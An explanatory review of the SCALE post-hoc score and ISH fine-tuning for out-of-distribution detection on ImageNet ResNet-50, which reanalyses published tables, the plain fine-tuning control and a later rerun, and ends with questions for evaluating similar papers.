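Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced a post-hoc method and a training-time method in *Scaling for Training-Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*. SCALE is a score for a frozen network, and intermediate tensor shaping (ISH) is a short fine-tuning procedure based on the same idea. The team tested both on the torchvision ResNet-50 and, unlike the outlier-exposure and energy papers, included a plain fine-tuning control. A later rerun by another researcher includes some combinations they left out, so the score and the training can be judged separately.

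### How SCALE rescales activations

SCALE is a simplified version of ASH. It processes each image in four steps:

1. Compute the penultimate activations $a_1, \dots, a_D$. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them.
2. Find the activations above the image's own $p$-th percentile $P_p(a)$. With $p$ = 85, these are the largest 307 or so.
3. Divide the sum of all the activations by the sum of those large ones to get $r$.
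4. Multiply every activation by $e^r$, pass the result through the final layer, and compute the energy score.

$$r = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_{a_j > P_p(a)} a_j}, \qquad z' = W(e^{r} a) + b$$

The factor is larger when an image's activations are more even. It was 2.9 for the four activations in the earlier ASH example (0.2, 0.5, 1 and 9). The activations 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.2 have the same total, but their factor is 5.6 when the top half is again counted as large. If ID images tend to have more even activations than OOD images, SCALE enlarges the ID logits more and widens the gap in energy.

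Xu and colleagues derive this from a simple model in which activations follow a normal distribution with negative values set to zero, and ID images have a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation. The same model implies that pruning is harmful, because removing small activations takes away a larger share of the total for ID images than for OOD images. In their measurements, as the model predicts, AUROC increased with scaling alone and decreased with pruning alone as $p$ rose to 85.

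Because SCALE multiplies all of an image's activations by one number, it should rarely change the predicted class. The final layer's bias $b$ isn't scaled, so the ranking of the logits could change in close cases. SCALE left accuracy at 76.18%, while ASH lowered it to 75.51%. A user of ASH could avoid that loss by taking the label from the unedited logits.

### How ISH changes the training

ISH uses the same factor to decide how much each training image counts. It starts from a trained network, because $r$ means little before the activations have settled, and leaves the forward pass unchanged. Only the update to the final layer's weights differs from ordinary fine-tuning:

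$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \sum_i \big(e^{r_i} a_i\big)^\top \nabla z_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\nabla z_i$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits of image $i$. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same formula without $e^{r_i}$. All earlier layers receive the ordinary gradient. If the two sets of activations above came from training images, the image with the even activations would count 1.9 times as much as the other.

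The formula also makes the final layer take larger steps for every image, because $r$ is never below 1 and so the factor is never below 2.7. As written, ISH therefore both reweights the images and raises the effective learning rate of one layer. A control that multiplied every image's contribution by the same average factor would separate the two effects, but Xu and colleagues don't report one.

### The audit record

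| Item | SCALE | ISH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Torchvision ResNet-50, trained for 90 epochs | The same |
| Further training | None | 10 epochs |
| Learning rate | Not applicable | 0.003, falling to 0 |
| Weight decay | Not applicable | 0.000005 |
| Training runs | One public network | Not stated |
| Outlier data | None | None |
| Tuning data | OpenOOD validation images, for the percentile | Not stated for the weight decay |
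| Scores compared | Nine on the ordinary network | SCALE only |
| ID accuracy | 76.18% | 76.74% |

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero at each training step. Xu and colleagues write that a smaller weight decay improved OOD detection. This suggests that they compared several values by their OOD results, but they don't say which images they used for this.

The choice of percentile is better documented. Near-OOD AUROC on the test sets was 79.31 at the 65th percentile, 81.36 at the 85th and 73.40 at the 95th. The percentile chosen on validation images was also the best of the seven on the test images, so tuning probably gave SCALE close to its best possible result on this network.

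The number of ISH runs matters because the results have no error bars. Xu and colleagues' code repository offers a single ISH checkpoint for download, so the result may come from one run. The file name, "ish_last", suggests that they kept the final epoch instead of picking the one with the best OOD results.

### The published cells

The grid below lists near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K, in that order. "Empty" marks a combination that the paper doesn't report.

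| Training | Accuracy | MSP | Energy | ASH | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torchvision checkpoint | 76.18% | 76.02 / 85.23 | 75.89 / 89.47 | 79.63 / 96.47 | 81.36 / 96.53 |
| Plain fine-tuning, 10 epochs | 76.84% | Empty | Empty | Empty | 82.67 / 96.24 |
| ISH, 10 epochs | 76.74% | Empty | Empty | Empty | 84.01 / 96.79 |
| AugMix, 180 epochs | 77.64% | Empty | Empty | Empty | 83.55 / 95.99 |
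| RegMixup, 30 extra epochs | 76.88% | Empty | Empty | Empty | 80.85 / 95.94 |
| LogitNorm, 30 extra epochs | 76.45% | 74.62 / 91.54 | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The paper also lists CIDER, but only with KNN. Its comparisons of ISH with LogitNorm and CIDER therefore change both the training method and the score. On near-OOD inputs, ISH with SCALE beats LogitNorm with MSP by 9.4 points, but SCALE on the untouched checkpoint already beats LogitNorm with MSP by 6.7 points.

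The headline gains have the same problem. In the abstract of their first preprint, Xu and colleagues (2023) reported gains of 1.85 points on near-OOD inputs and 0.74 on far-OOD inputs, without naming the baseline. These gains equal the differences between ISH with SCALE and the AugMix network with ASH in the OpenOOD results of Zhang and colleagues. With SCALE as the score for both networks, ISH leads AugMix by 0.46 points on near-OOD inputs and 0.80 on far-OOD inputs. The published version of the abstract omits the reported gains.

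### What the control changes

The row for plain fine-tuning, which the paper calls "TorchVision Model Extended", has the same starting checkpoint and number of extra epochs as ISH. It splits the gain under SCALE into two parts:

| Change in SCALE's result | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more epochs of ordinary training | +1.31 | −0.29 | −0.51 | +1.95 |
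| ISH instead of ordinary fine-tuning | +1.34 | +0.55 | −3.52 | −2.86 |
| Total | +2.65 | +0.26 | −4.03 | −0.91 |

Without the control, a reader would credit ISH with 2.65 points of near-OOD AUROC, about twice what it added. On far-OOD inputs, the reader would give ISH too little credit, because further training alone made detection slightly worse and ISH more than offset that loss. ISH accounts for half of the near-OOD improvement in AUROC but almost 90% of the improvement in FPR95.

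OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K comparison lacks this control. Further training may have had similar effects on its fine-tuned networks, though the schedule and scores were different.

The control would be stronger if Xu and colleagues had stated its weight decay. If the control kept a larger weight decay than ISH did, that difference could explain some of the 1.34 points. The lack of repeated runs is probably less serious for near-OOD inputs. If the spread between runs resembles the 0.19 points that ASH showed on ImageNet-200, the gap is about five standard errors.

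Classification accuracy rose by 0.66 points with plain fine-tuning and 0.56 with ISH. Since ISH is slightly less accurate than this control, a better classifier can't explain its advantage in detection. Accuracy also directly explains little of the total gain. Even if AUROC were 23 points higher on correctly classified images than on misclassified ones, as it is for MSP, a 0.56-point rise in accuracy would add only about 0.13 points to AUROC.

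### Does the AdaSCALE rerun conflict with these results?

*AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) introduces a successor to SCALE and reruns the original for comparison. One table lists SCALE on ResNet-50 with an AUROC of 76.41 on near-OOD inputs and 95.62 on far-OOD inputs. That table covers networks trained with ISH, so the figures to compare are 84.01 and 96.79, not 81.36 and 96.53. The rerun already looks like a failed replication next to the lower pair, and the correct comparison widens the near-OOD gap to 7.6 points.

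The test sets are the likely explanation. Regmi adds ImageNet-O to the official near-OOD group in OpenOOD and Places to the far-OOD group. For SCALE on the ordinary checkpoint, both papers list each test set separately:

| Test set | Xu and colleagues | Regmi |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 77.35 | 77.35 |
| NINCO | 85.37 | 85.37 |
| ImageNet-O | Not used | 59.89 |
| **Near-OOD average** | 81.36 | 74.20 |
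| iNaturalist | 98.02 | 98.02 |
| Textures | 97.63 | 97.63 |
| OpenImage-O | 93.95 | 93.95 |
| Places | Not used | 91.96 |
| **Far-OOD average** | 96.53 | 95.39 |

All five shared results agree to two decimal places. Regmi's results with the percentile fixed at 85 are identical to those listed for SCALE, so the tuning matches as well. The seven-point drop in the near-OOD average comes entirely from ImageNet-O, whose creators selected images that fooled a ResNet-50. MSP gets an AUROC of 28.60 on it, far worse than chance.

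Regmi doesn't list separate test sets for the ISH network, but the averages allow a check. If this is the network that Xu and colleagues tested, its AUROC on ImageNet-O must be

$$3 \times 76.41 - 2 \times 84.01 \approx 61.2$$

and the same calculation gives 92.1 for Places. Both are slightly higher than the ordinary network's results, as one would expect after training that helps a little. The extra test sets can therefore account for the whole difference, and there is no sign of a conflict.

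This doesn't prove that the checkpoints are the same. Regmi doesn't say where the ISH networks came from. The public ISH checkpoint is a ResNet-50, but the rerun includes an ISH-trained ResNet-101, so at least one of the networks probably came from a new training run.

### More scores on the ISH network

The rerun also fills many of the empty cells in the ISH row. Regmi applied 11 scores to both the ordinary and the ISH-trained ResNet-50. The table shows AUROC for six of these scores, averaged over Regmi's larger groups of test sets.

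| Score | Near, ordinary | Near, ISH | Gain | Far, ordinary | Far, ISH | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.21 | 62.16 | 1.95 | 84.06 | 84.64 | 0.58 |
| Energy | 64.52 | 66.46 | 1.94 | 88.09 | 88.83 | 0.74 |
| ReAct | 68.81 | 70.81 | 2.00 | 92.98 | 93.49 | 0.51 |
| ASH | 71.33 | 73.46 | 2.13 | 94.43 | 94.67 | 0.24 |
| SCALE | 74.20 | 76.41 | 2.21 | 95.39 | 95.62 | 0.23 |
| AdaSCALE-A | 78.98 | 80.86 | 1.88 | 96.14 | 96.46 | 0.32 |

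All 11 scores improve with ISH training, by 1.66 to 2.21 points on near-OOD inputs and by 0.04 to 0.74 on far-OOD ones. The gain from ISH therefore depends little on the score. Although ISH takes its weighting from SCALE, it helps MSP nearly as much as it helps SCALE on near-OOD inputs, and more on far-OOD inputs, where MSP has more room to improve.

Regmi didn't run a plain fine-tuning control, so these gains include the effect of ten more epochs of training. All 11 scores depend on the final layer, the only one whose update ISH changes directly. Applying KNN to the ISH network and a plain fine-tuned control would show whether the features improved too.

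ISH helped less on ResNet-101. SCALE gained only 0.38 points on near-OOD inputs there and lost 0.10 on far-OOD inputs. (The ResNet-101 results for two other scores, LTS and OptFS, repeat the ResNet-50 results digit for digit, which looks like a copying error.)

### What the evidence supports

The best evidence for the score is the comparison between SCALE and ASH on the same frozen ResNet-50. The version of ASH that Xu and colleagues tested uses the same scaling factor as SCALE, so the two scores differ only in pruning. Leaving out the pruning adds 1.73 points on near-OOD inputs and 0.06 on far-OOD inputs, although ASH remains slightly ahead on Textures. OpenOOD reports a lower near-OOD result for ASH, 78.17, presumably from a different version. Using that result as the baseline would almost double SCALE's near-OOD lead.

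The advantage doesn't extend to all networks. Across Regmi's eight architectures, SCALE's average near-OOD AUROC is 70.42, almost the same as MSP's 70.32. SCALE beats MSP by 14 points on ResNet-50 but trails it by 12 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and by 21 on EfficientNetV2-L. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) likewise found that scores of this type do very well on ResNet-50, the network used in the papers that introduced them, but generalise poorly to other architectures. SCALE's results also varied across training recipes for ResNet-50.

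The evidence for ISH training is narrower. ISH improves on plain fine-tuning by 1.34 points on near-OOD inputs and 0.55 on far-OOD inputs, but this comparison covers only one ResNet-50 checkpoint and one score. ISH is likely to help other logit-based scores too, but the rerun can't separate that benefit from the effect of further training. It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from favouring images with even activations, as Xu and colleagues intended, or from the larger steps in the final layer and the smaller weight decay.

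ISH with SCALE had the highest AUROC in the paper in both OOD groups. On near-OOD inputs, it beat MSP on the ordinary network by 7.99 points, of which SCALE contributed 5.34, further training 1.31 and ISH 1.34. On far-OOD inputs, SCALE contributed 11.30 of the 11.56 points. Someone who already has this ResNet-50 can get most of the improvement by using SCALE, without any training.

AdaSCALE-A, a newer post-hoc score, has since outperformed ISH with SCALE. It slightly perturbs each image and scales the activations less if the largest ones shift a lot. On the ordinary checkpoint, it averages 84.4 on OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets and 97.3 on its three far-OOD sets, compared with 84.0 and 96.8 for ISH with SCALE. It takes about 2.9 times as long as SCALE, or 1.6 times as long if the pixels to perturb are chosen at random. Fine-tuning with ISH is still worth considering because it also improves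 AdaSCALE-A.

### Questions to ask of a similar paper

1. **Did the researchers train the starting checkpoint further without the new method?** Here, that control halved the near-OOD gain in AUROC credited to ISH.
2. **Did the control share every other setting?** Its weight decay is unknown, and the final layer took smaller steps than under ISH.
3. **Which scores did they apply to each network?** Xu and colleagues tested ISH only with SCALE, and it took the rerun to show that other scores improve by similar amounts.
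4. **What is the baseline for the headline gain?** The advantage over AugMix on near-OOD inputs fell from 1.85 points to 0.46 once both networks had the same score.
5. **Which test sets are in the average?** Adding ImageNet-O lowered SCALE's near-OOD average by seven points without changing the result on any shared test set.
6. **How many training runs were there, and which images guided the tuning?** The paper gives no number of runs for ISH and doesn't say how the team chose its weight decay.
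7. **Does the result hold on another architecture?** SCALE fell well behind MSP on a vision transformer, and ISH added only 0.38 points to SCALE's near-OOD result on ResNet-101.
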